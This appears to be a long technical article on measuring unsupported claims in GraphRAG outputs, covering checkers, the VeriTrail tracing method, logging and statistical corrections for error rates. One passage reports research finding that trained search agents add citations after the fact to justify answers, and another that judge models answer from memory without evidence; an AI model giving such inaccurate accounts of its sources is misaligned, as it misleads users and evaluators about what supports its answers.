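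The classifier's scores had almost no relation to the ratings for unsupported claims, the most common fault. The correlation was −0.058, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. With only 51 summaries, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.33 and 0.22, so a weak relation is possible but a strong one is unlikely. The correlation with the six ratings combined was 0.304. Someone who saw only that figure might think the classifier was a rough but usable guide, and would miss its failure on unsupported claims.

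The classifier probably failed to flag unsupported claims because it gave nearly everything a low entailment score. Average entailment was between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three models, although the annotator found most other aspects of the summaries fairly faithful. If supported sentences also score near zero, the scores can't separate them from unsupported ones. A registry record full of outcome data is very different from the short sentences on which developers usually train NLI classifiers, and averaging over a whole summary makes one bad sentence even harder to detect. Williams suggests instead that a plausible claim can receive a normal entailment score as long as it doesn't contradict the record, but NLI has a neutral label for such claims, so a classifier that worked well would give them a low score.

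This also weakens the study's main result. Williams added research abstracts to the models' prompts, selecting them partly using a medical knowledge graph. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, a small but statistically significant change. Since the score doesn't track unsupported claims, the increase isn't evidence that the graph reduced them.

### Partial support and invalid inference

An unsupported claim often shares most of its content with the source, as "Orvane's founder joined Tessio in Oslo" does. The evidence-removal test in *FactCG* left part of the evidence for each claim in the shortened documents, and its results suggest that checkers accept many claims of this kind.

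Checkers also reject valid inferences. Dušek and Kasner's classifier rejected "cheap" as a description of a restaurant with prices under £20, and "adult-only" for one that wasn't family-friendly, though the second inference is debatable. GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims in a Wikipedia dataset, and in many of its errors there it rejected a fair paraphrase or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail.

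These two kinds of error don't reliably cancel out. The reported rate will be too high if the generated text contains many fair paraphrases and few false combinations, and too low in the opposite case.

Simple rules for particular errors can introduce more errors than they catch. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On the test set, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. A supported claim may contain a total, a rounded figure or a converted unit that isn't in the source, so a mismatch is better used to flag a claim for human review than to reject it.

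### Gaps filled from training

A language model acting as a judge may accept a claim because it learned the fact in training, even if the source doesn't contain it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia. Each model had to label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cite the sentences it based the label on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and repeated the question, up to four times.

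Once the evidence is gone, the right answer is "not enough information". The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each model kept when the researchers still counted the old answer as correct, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy with full evidence | Remaining after first deletion | Remaining after fourth deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
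| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary further training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after the first deletion overstate the problem, because a model may have cited the wrong sentence or the fact may appear twice in the document. Those explanations are less convincing after four deletions, when GPT-4o-mini and Llama still gave many of their original answers, citing either irrelevant sentences or nothing.

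On claims from scientific papers, the same models kept far less of their accuracy after four deletions, with GPT-4o-mini keeping 1% and Llama 7%. They may have memorized fewer of these facts, but the abstracts are also short, so the models soon run out of sentences to cite. Memorization is likely to be a bigger problem for a graph about famous people than for one built from a company's internal files.

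The two trained versions of Llama had nearly the same accuracy but responded in opposite ways to missing evidence. The training data probably explains the difference. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, so ordinary training contained no examples of that answer. In their own method, each training claim appears once with its evidence and once without, and the model learns to change its answer. The model trained this way was less accurate on unfamiliar material, scoring 74.9% on claims about climate change, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary version. All the test claims had evidence to begin with, so the results don't show how well either model would recognise a claim that had never had any support.

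Before relying on any judge, an evaluator can run the same test by taking a sample of accepted claims, deleting the supporting passages and checking the claims again. If many still pass, the judge is probably relying on memory or guesswork, or the evidence was repeated elsewhere in the source.

### Agreement with human ratings

A broader comparison measures how closely checkers' scores follow human ratings. *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) did this for 29 methods of scoring text written from triples, ranging from word overlap to prompted language models. The methods based on language models did well overall, but the best correlations with human ratings were lower than those found for other kinds of text generation. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* extends this kind of scoring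 to English, Russian and five languages with much less training data, such as Breton and Xhosa. Its NLI-based metric followed existing human judgments more closely than earlier metrics that need no reference text.

Which checker agrees best with human ratings depends on which set of ratings is used. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared several checkers with two sets of human ratings for WebNLG texts. The table shows how well the checkers' scores correlate with the ratings for precision, meaning how much of the text the graph supports. XQDT is Efimov-Zhang and colleagues' own method, based on fine-tuned models.

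| Checker | Newer precision ratings | WebNLG 2020 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dušek and Kasner's NLI method | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| XQDT with Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| XQDT with Qwen3 14B | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the newer ratings, the smaller XQDT model is clearly ahead, and the larger one does worse than the method from 2020. On the older ratings, all but one of the checkers score about the same. The larger XQDT model had scored slightly better than the smaller one on synthetic errors, so scores on synthetic errors are a poor basis for choosing between checkers.

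In a third comparison, on automatically generated pairs of graphs and texts, XQDT with Qwen3 8B had an F1 score of 69 and GPT-5.1 had 68. The annotators reviewed the errors that XQDT had reported and added any it had missed, which may have favoured XQDT.

Additions remain the hardest errors to detect. On the E2E restaurant texts, Dušek and Kasner's method had an F1 score of 78 for finding texts with missing facts but only 32 for finding texts with added ones. No version of XQDT scored above 24 for additions. Three prompted open-weight models caught 80% to 93% of the texts labelled as having additions, but fewer than one in twenty of the texts they flagged had that label.

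Poor labels account for at least part of these results, since even a perfect checker would score low against them. The E2E annotators barely agreed on which texts had additions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.104, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Dušek and Kasner had already rejected the crowdsourced E2E labels as unreliable and used a script instead.

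## Finding the step that introduced an unsupported claim

A check against the source can show that "Dell joined Tessio in Oslo" is unsupported, but not how the claim got into the answer. The model may have misread the passage when building the graph or added the city when answering the question. The difference matters for repairs because an error in the graph can turn up in any later answer. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses the term "propagation" for errors in which later steps build on earlier unsupported content.

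VeriTrail, the method Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduce in *VeriTrail*, looks for the faulty step by working backwards from the answer. They tested it on GraphRAG. They point out that comparing the claim with every text the system wrote along the way is difficult because there may be more than 100,000 such texts, and because a claim may depend on several of them at once, so that none supports it by itself.

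### The steps in GraphRAG

GraphRAG's language model writes new text in five steps: extraction, merging of descriptions, community reports, partial answers and the final answer. The first three run once, to build the graph and its reports, and the last two run for every question.

Edge and colleagues explain that some of the text written in one step doesn't reach the next. If the descriptions for one of the smallest communities don't all fit in the prompt for its report, the software adds those attached to the best-connected entities first and omits the rest. It shuffles the reports at random before dividing them into batches for the partial answers. It then adds the partial answers to the final prompt, highest helpfulness score first, until the prompt is full.

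### Working back from the answer

VeriTrail needs a record of every chunk, description, report, partial answer and final answer. It treats each of these texts as a node, with an arrow from each text to whatever the model wrote from it. This network is separate from the knowledge graph, since it contains texts instead of people and companies.

VeriTrail uses Claimify to extract claims from the final answer, then checks each claim in rounds. The first round covers the texts used directly to generate the final answer. VeriTrail splits them into numbered sentences, and a language model picks those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. VeriTrail discards any number that doesn't match a real sentence, so the model can't invent evidence.

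The model then labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If it found no relevant sentences, the claim automatically counts as not fully supported. If the evidence comes from an original chunk, the model receives the whole chunk. If it comes from an intermediate text, the model receives a summary of the chosen sentences, because a sentence like "He served as its CEO" is unclear out of context.

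The next round moves one step back towards the source. After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, VeriTrail checks only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it checks the inputs of every text in the round, in case the model overlooked something. The search ends when there is nothing left to check, or when the number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts reaches a limit set by the user.

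If the final verdict is "not fully supported", VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim was fully supported and attributes the error to the step that produced the supporting text in that round. If every verdict was "not fully supported", it attributes the error to the final answer. If the claim never had full support and at least one verdict was inconclusive, it does not identify a step.

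Take the faulty merge that produced "Dell joined Tessio's Oslo head office in 2015", and suppose that every later step repeated the mistake. With a failure limit of two, the search for "Dell joined Tessio in Oslo" would go like this:

| Round | Texts checked | Relevant content | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Partial answers | Dell joined Tessio in Oslo | Fully supported |
| 2 | Community reports | Dell joined Tessio in Oslo | Fully supported |
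| 3 | Merged description of Tessio | Dell joined the Oslo head office in 2015 | Fully supported |
| 4 | Separate descriptions | Dell joined in 2015; the head office is now in Oslo | Not fully supported |
| 5 | Original passage | Dell joined in 2015; the head office moved to Oslo in 2018 | Not fully supported |

The merged description is the supporting text closest to the source, so VeriTrail attributes the error to merging.

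Real errors can be less clear-cut, as an example in Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* shows. The claim was that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. A partial answer stated only that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, so the first verdict was "not fully supported". In the second round, the only relevant sentence came from a community report, which described battery disposal and repair as influencing China's electric-car market. The claim failed again, and VeriTrail attributed the error to the final answer.

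However, the partial answer had already connected battery repair to weak sales, a connection that was missing from the sentence in the report. Unless the model overlooked something in the reports, the error developed over two steps, and VeriTrail's rule assigned all of it to the second.

Readers can also use the same record to trace a supported claim back to its source. In the post's other example, four sentences connect a claim about efforts to lower the cost of diabetes supplies to a news article about a proposed cap on insulin prices in North Carolina.

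### The test on news articles

Metropolitansky and Larson ran GraphRAG on 1,479 news articles covering 148 stories, totaling about 1.2 million tokens. They took the articles from DiverseSumm, which has nine or ten articles for each story and a set of questions that several of the articles answer from different angles. They then asked 20 questions, each about a different story. The questions ranged from narrow ones, such as a carmaker's strategy for an electric model, to broad ones, such as the long-term effects of higher interest rates.

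The network for each question had about 114,000 nodes. The networks shared almost all of them, because only the partial and final answers differ between questions. The 20 answers contained 560 claims.

Four paid annotators labelled the claims using the nine or ten articles on the relevant story. One of the two researchers also labelled every claim, with access to all 1,479 articles. In the final labels, 26% of the claims were not fully supported, meaning the articles contradicted at least one part or didn't provide enough evidence for it. For 13% of the claims, the story's own articles weren't enough to decide, so a check limited to them could have given a different rate.

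The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which nobody reported being unsure, and 0.38 for the rest. The majority label was final for 81% of claims. The researcher decided the others because they needed evidence from outside the story's articles, there was no majority, or the annotators had made a mistake. Another careful team might therefore arrive at a somewhat different rate.

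Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o released in May and August 2024 built the graph and wrote the answers. The 26% figure is for GraphRAG with those models on these questions, and current systems could do much better or fail in other ways.

### Comparison with other checkers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared VeriTrail with six other checkers on the same claims. The retrieval checker found the 15 chunks most similar to each claim, then had GPT-4o judge the claim using VeriTrail's verdict prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro received all the articles at once, while GPT-4.1 mini received as many as would fit, usually about 80%. The other three were NLI checkers, including INFUSE, which ranks single sentences as evidence, and a larger version of MiniCheck.

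| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, failure limit 1 | 76.2% | 89.8% | 55.1% | 83.0% |
| VeriTrail, failure limit 3 | 96.7% | 55.9% | 84.5% | 76.3% |
| Retrieval with GPT-4o | 90.5% | 57.5% | 66.4% | 74.0% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 95.4% | 43.3% | 75.3% | 69.4% |
| AlignScore | 70.3% | 55.1% | 37.6% | 62.7% |
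| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.8% | 29.1% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.1% | 70.1% | 29.4% | 57.6% |
| INFUSE | 0.3% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 50.1% |

VeriTrail had the best balanced accuracy, but its verdicts depended heavily on the failure limit. It would report about 40% of these claims as unsupported with a limit of one, but only about 16% with a limit of three. The annotators judged about 25% of the same claims unsupported, slightly below 26% because the comparison leaves out inconclusive verdicts.

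The high figure isn't surprising because, with a limit of one, VeriTrail rejects a claim as soon as the partial answers fail to support it, without checking any articles. This is reasonable for finding claims that a person should review, but it is a poor measure of support in the source.

Working backwards seems to help. On a subset of seven questions, Metropolitansky and Larson replaced VeriTrail's method of choosing sentences with the retrieval checker's similarity search. This version had a balanced accuracy of 78% to 83%, compared with 67% to 71% for retrieval alone and 86% for the full method. In a similar test on summaries of novels, the benefit of working backwards was less clear.

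With GPT-4o, VeriTrail cost $1.22 to $2.12 per claim, compared with $2.41 for human annotation and about four cents for the retrieval checker. Switching VeriTrail to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced its cost to 14 cents, and it still had higher balanced accuracy than the retrieval checker with the same model.

### Where the errors seem to start

The next table shows where VeriTrail placed the errors. The shares cover only unsupported claims that it had correctly identified.

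| Step | Texts written | Share of errors | Reported 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 95,465 | 15% | 12% to 18% |
| Merging | 11,974 | 9% | 7% to 12% |
| Community reports | 3,650 | 41% | 36% to 45% |
| Partial answers | About 79 per question | 13% | 10% to 16% |
| Final answer | 1 per question | 22% | 19% to 26% |

By these estimates, 65% of the errors were in GraphRAG's stored texts before anyone asked a question. Checking the community reports once, before using them, might therefore prevent more errors than rewriting the prompt for the final answer.

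An extraction error counts toward these shares only if it reaches an answer, and most of the 95,465 extracted descriptions had no bearing on these questions. The shares are therefore not the error rates of the individual steps, and the 15% can't be compared with the results of extraction audits, which check the triples themselves.

The estimates also come from very few claims. They average the results of 15 versions of VeriTrail with different models or settings, each contributing about 32 claims from the same seven questions. Those questions have only about 50 unsupported claims, so the versions' results mostly cover the same ones. The reported intervals treat every version's result as a separate observation, which makes them much too narrow. With 32 independent claims, the interval for community reports would be roughly 26% to 58%.

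VeriTrail inferred all of these stages, and nobody independently identified the faulty steps. The annotators judged only the claims in the final answers. The 15 versions produced similar distributions, but they all used the same rule, so they could share its mistakes.

One wrong intermediate verdict can make VeriTrail attribute an unsupported claim to the wrong step. VeriTrail accepted a claim that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants", apparently because the model used background knowledge that Google and Oracle are such companies. If the model wrongly judges that a text near the source supports a claim, VeriTrail will attribute the error to too early a step.

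In another case, VeriTrail rejected a correct claim about Nike's clothing sales in North America because the region's name was in a heading several lines above the sentence it selected. If VeriTrail misses evidence like this in an intermediate text and the failure limit is one, it will trace an unsupported claim to a later step than the one that introduced it.

Research on multi-agent systems gives another reason for caution. In tests where the faulty step is known, the best method in *BLADE* (2026) identifies it 57.6% of the time, and the best in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) 50.0%. Those tasks differ from tracing claims through GraphRAG, so the figures don't measure VeriTrail's accuracy. Still, it makes sense to check a sample of the inferred stages by hand before planning expensive repairs based on them.

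The results for novels partly support the overall pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 22 books in stages, and 14% of the claims in the final summaries were unsupported. VeriTrail attributed 47% of the errors it detected to the step in which the models first condensed their own summaries. Community reports are similar in that the model writes them from its own descriptions.

### Agents that explore the graph

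In some newer systems, an agent searches the graph, follows links and opens passages in no fixed order until it is ready to answer, then cites a few entities as evidence. *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, from May 2026, tests whether those citations account for the answer.

The researchers built a graph of 1,815 entities for 30 questions that require combining facts. They set aside five questions that the model, Mistral Small 4, could answer without any documents. On average, the agents visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two. The researchers then altered the graph and ran the agents again.

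The experiment tested three kinds of agent. One worked freely, another had to submit its evidence before answering, and the third could cite only entities it had visited. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25. The figures for random removal are rounded averages.

| Change to the graph | Free agent | Evidence first | Visited only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 |
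| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Same number of other entities removed at random | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Only cited entities kept | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| All entities kept, but text available only for cited ones | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Entities visited but not cited removed | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The citations matter, because removing the cited entities reduced each agent's correct answers by about half or more. But they don't fully account for the answers. With only the cited entities left, the evidence-first agent's correct answers fell from 20 to 7. Restoring the other entities without their text raised that number to 15.

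These results don't show that the citations failed to support the answers, because the uncited entities may have been mainly a route to the evidence. With so few questions, the free agent's drop from 19 to 17 could easily be chance. Removing the entities the agent had visited but not cited changed 32% of its answers, compared with 31% for random removal, which usually took away fewer entities.

Training agents to answer correctly may not make their citations show more accurately which sources they used. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents trained this way with the models they started from, on four datasets, and measures how often they add citations after the fact to justify an answer. The rate did not clearly change in 11 of the 12 comparisons and rose by three percentage points in the other.

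### What the system has to log

Tracing an unsupported claim to the step that introduced it requires the system to save its intermediate texts and record which texts went into each prompt. GraphRAG's standard tables, listed in Microsoft's *Outputs*, contain only some of this information.

| Step | What to save | In GraphRAG's standard tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | Each chunk and the document it came from | Yes |
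| Extraction | Each separate description and its chunk | Only the final description and a list of chunks |
| Merging | The descriptions sent to the model and the merged result | Only the result |
| Community reports | The exact contents of the prompt and the report | The report and the community's members, but not the prompt |
| Partial answers | The reports in each batch, the draft and its score | No |
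| Final answer | The drafts in the final prompt and the answer | No |

Without the separate descriptions, nobody can tell an extraction error from a merging error. In the Dell example, round 4 would be impossible, so the search would go straight from the false merged description to the passage.

A tracer needs the exact prompt, because a list of a community's members doesn't show which descriptions the model received. Microsoft's *Default Configuration Mode (using YAML/JSON)* describes a limit on how much text the model receives when it merges descriptions or writes a report. If a description didn't fit, a tracer working from the full list might find support in text the model never received and attribute the unsupported claim to the wrong step.

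Partial answers need to be saved during the run, because random shuffling can put the reports in different batches next time. GraphRAG caches model responses when it builds the graph, to speed up repeat runs. Some of the missing descriptions may be recoverable from this cache, but someone would have to match each response to its entity and chunk.

Chunk size affects how easily a reader can trace a claim to its source. Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow* gives a default of 300 tokens and warns that larger chunks produce less meaningful references. Saving the exact sentence behind each description would help more, if someone checks whether that sentence supports the description.

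An agent's log should list, in order, every search it ran, every entity it visited and every passage it opened. A log of citations alone would omit about ten of the twelve entities the free agent typically visited.

Another option is to compute the answer with a database query instead of having a model write it. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, do this and automatically record which statements the query used and how it combined them. The record takes the form of a polynomial, in which multiplication means that the answer needs both statements and addition means that either is enough. Suppose that two documents, a and b, each state that Dell founded Orvane, and a third, c, states that she joined Tessio. The record for "Orvane's founder joined Tessio" would be

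**(a + b) × c**

Each letter links to the source text of one statement, so a reader can see that the claim would still be supported without statement a but not without statement c.

This removes the need to guess which texts contributed to the answer, but it works only for questions that can be written as queries. A person still has to judge whether each statement matches its source and whether the query fits the question. El Amrani and Galárraga's demonstration covers 400 cases from two sets of questions that require combining facts, and it reveals extraction and query errors even in some cases with correct final answers.

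## Estimating the true rate and deciding what to filter

VeriTrail flagged about 40% of a set of GraphRAG claims with a failure limit of one, and about 16% with a limit of three. People judged about 25% of the same claims unsupported. An evaluator who knows how often a checker flags supported claims and how often it misses unsupported ones can correct the checker's estimate of the unsupported rate.

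### Correcting the flagged rate

Two numbers describe a checker's mistakes: sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims it flags, and specificity, the share of supported claims it passes. Some papers swap the terms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, which is specificity here.

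The percentages that Metropolitansky and Larson published for VeriTrail imply 127 unsupported and 390 supported claims, a true rate of 24.6%.

| | Failure limit 1 | Failure limit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims flagged, of 127 | 114 | 71 |
| Supported claims flagged, of 390 | 93 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 89.8% | 55.9% |
| Specificity | 76.2% | 96.7% |
| Flagged rate, of 517 | 40.0% | 16.2% |

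Every flag falls on either an unsupported claim or a supported one, so

**flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

For a limit of one, that is 0.246 × 0.898 + 0.754 × 0.238 = 0.40. Rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For VeriTrail it gives:

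- limit of one: (0.400 + 0.762 − 1) ÷ (0.898 + 0.762 − 1) = 0.162 ÷ 0.660 ≈ 25%
- limit of three: (0.162 + 0.967 − 1) ÷ (0.559 + 0.967 − 1) = 0.129 ÷ 0.526 ≈ 25%

The two results had to agree because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same claims as the flagged rates. In practice, an evaluator measures sensitivity and specificity on a small set of claims that people have labelled (the calibration set) and applies them to a much larger unlabelled set.

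The corrected rate also covers only the scored claims. Metropolitansky and Larson left out 8% of their 560 claims because at least one checker had called them inconclusive. Since 26% of all the claims were unsupported, roughly four in ten of the omitted ones must have been unsupported, compared with one in four of the rest. Anyone who drops inconclusive claims should report how many there were.

### When the correction fails

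The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags supported and unsupported claims equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

The human check of 110 WebNLG graphs provides an extreme case, in which the checker is too weak for the correction to work. DeepSeek flagged one of Nemotron's nine faulty texts and five of its 101 sound ones, so its sensitivity was 11%, its specificity 95% and J only 0.06. In the full test set, DeepSeek flagged 8.5% of Nemotron's texts, and the correction raises that to 58%, whereas the human readers found faults in 8.2% of the sample.

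The result can be negative if the flagged rate is lower than the share of supported claims that the checker is assumed to flag by mistake. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-disease surveys, warns that a true rate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Some researchers replace negative results with zero. This is reasonable when the result is close enough to zero for chance to explain it, but a result far below zero suggests that the checker behaves differently on the new material.

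A detector often behaves differently on the calibration set than on the text being measured when the two come from different sources. On summaries of novels, VeriTrail had a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 82.8% with a limit of one, and 70.8% and 96.4% with a limit of three. Correcting the news results with these figures gives a rate of 33% for a limit of one and 19% for a limit of three, although the true rate was about 25% and the method and language model were the same.

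Comparing two text generators is even riskier, because a checker may detect one generator's errors better than the other's. DeepSeek caught at least ten of T5-large's 14 faulty texts but only one of Nemotron's nine, so the same sensitivity estimate can't be used for both.

Correcting a judge's scores with one calibration set shared between models can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration set widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

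Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J, with their intervals, separately for each model being compared. Similar values of J are reassuring but don't guarantee a sound result. In mathematics, the gap in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear 9-point difference between two models that were actually 0.3 points apart.

### Prediction-powered inference

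Another way to use a calibration set is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator measures how far the checker's overall rate is off on the labelled claims, then subtracts that error from its rate on the unlabelled ones:

**true rate = flagged rate on unlabelled claims − (flagged rate − unsupported rate) on labelled claims**

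Suppose a checker flags 40% of 5,000 unlabelled claims as unsupported. Annotators label another 200 claims drawn at random from the same answers and find 49 unsupported, while the checker flags 80. The checker overstates the rate by 31 in 200, or 15.5 points, so the estimated rate of unsupported claims is 40 − 15.5 = 24.5%.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) starts from the rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the checker's verdicts, with a weight that depends on how informative they are. If the verdicts are nearly random, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled sample. This makes PPI++ much safer than the correction formula when J is small, though Fiedler found that it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

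*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than the correction formula in large samples. The table shows the margin on either side of the estimate in a 95% interval, calculated by applying the paper's variance formulas to VeriTrail's error rates. The calculation assumes 200 randomly chosen labelled claims and 5,000 unlabelled ones, and treats the claims as independent.

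| Method | Failure limit 1 | Failure limit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±6.0 points | ±6.0 points |
| Correction formula | ±8.6 points | ±7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.1 points | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±4.8 points |

Running the checker on 5,000 claims and applying the correction formula gives a less precise estimate of the unsupported rate than counting the unsupported claims among the 200 that humans labeled. The formula uses the human labels only to estimate the checker's errors, not to estimate the unsupported rate directly.

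Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction formula beats human labels alone, given an unlimited supply of checked claims. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 88% on both when the true rate is 25%, and about 96% when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the threshold, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the correction formula still works when the labelled claims have a different unsupported rate from the new ones, as long as the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose half of the labelled claims were unsupported because someone had deliberately collected difficult cases. With a limit of one, VeriTrail would flag about 57% of them, which overstates the rate by 7 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 7 points from the 40% flagged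 in the new batch, giving 33% when the true rate is 25%.

The choice of method depends mainly on where the labels come from. If annotators can label a random sample of the claims being measured, PPI++ is the better method. If the only labels come from an earlier project, the correction formula is worth trying, with a small new sample to test whether the checker still behaves the same way.

The labelled claims used to estimate the rate can't also be used to write the checker's prompt or choose its threshold. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate. A threshold tuned on the labelled claims will look more accurate on them than it is on other claims.

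A related method, which is easier to explain, has people label a random sample of the claims that the checker flagged and another of those it passed. With a limit of one, VeriTrail flagged 40.0% of claims. Of these, 55.1% were unsupported, as were 4.2% of those it passed, so the overall unsupported rate is 0.400 × 0.551 + 0.600 × 0.042 = 24.6%. People's labels can also be used to estimate how many unsupported claims would remain after filtering out the flagged ones.

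### Claims from one answer are not independent

Even perfect labels leave sampling error. In the WebNLG check, people found 9 faulty texts among 110, or 8.2%. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3% to 13%, but it is unreliable when the count is this small. The Wilson interval is better:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is 0.082, n is 110 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 4% to 15%.

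That calculation assumes that each text is a separate observation, but claims often aren't independent of each other. If GraphRAG has falsely merged the two Mara Dells, an answer about Orvane's founder may contain three or four claims about her bakery in Ghent, all unsupported for the same reason. After checking the first, an evaluator learns little from checking the others.

Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

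**design effect = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation**

The correlation measures how much more alike two claims from the same answer are than two from different answers. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative.

VeriTrail's news test had 560 claims from 20 answers, an average of 28 each. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7, so the 560 claims give about as much information as 151 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, so the table also shows other values.

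| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | 95% interval around 26% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 560 | 22% to 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 238 | 20% to 32% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 151 | 19% to 33% |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 88 | 17% to 35% |

These intervals are still slightly too narrow, because 20 answers are few and some are longer than others.

It is usually better to check a few claims from many answers than every claim from a few answers. With the same amount of labelling and the same correlation of 0.1, five claims from each of 112 answers would give as much information as 400 independent claims.

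With real GraphRAG data, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the correlation. A cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap, resampling papers instead of answers, to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. Each of 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each round then draws new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

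Resampling answers doesn't capture variation between graphs. All 20 VeriTrail answers came from a single graph, so a mistake in one of its community reports could affect several of them. The intervals above apply only to other questions put to that graph. To learn how GraphRAG performs on new document collections, someone would have to build several graphs and resample those.

### Disagreement between annotators

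All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that some fixed procedure settles their differences. But careful annotators often disagree, and collecting more claims doesn't fix that.

In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) describe a dataset now known as AmbiFC. It contains about 11,000 claims based on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators judged whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported each claim. Two people read every section, and three more joined if either had found evidence for or against the claim. Agreement was fairly low, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.361 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

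The type of disagreement matters as much as the amount. Annotators were divided between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 of the tasks, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in 6,248. An unsupported-claim rate treats neutral and refuted alike, so disagreement between those two labels doesn't affect it, but disagreement between "supported" and "neutral", the largest group, does.

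Smaller studies show the same pattern. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), four people labelled the same 50 examples, and their kappa was 0.65 for entailment and 0.62 for contradiction but only 0.44 for neutral. Metropolitansky and Larson compare agreement among VeriTrail's annotators with a later analysis of AmbiFC, in which Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 where annotators felt certain and 0.21 where they didn't. VeriTrail's annotators agreed somewhat more on both kinds of claim, although they read much longer texts.

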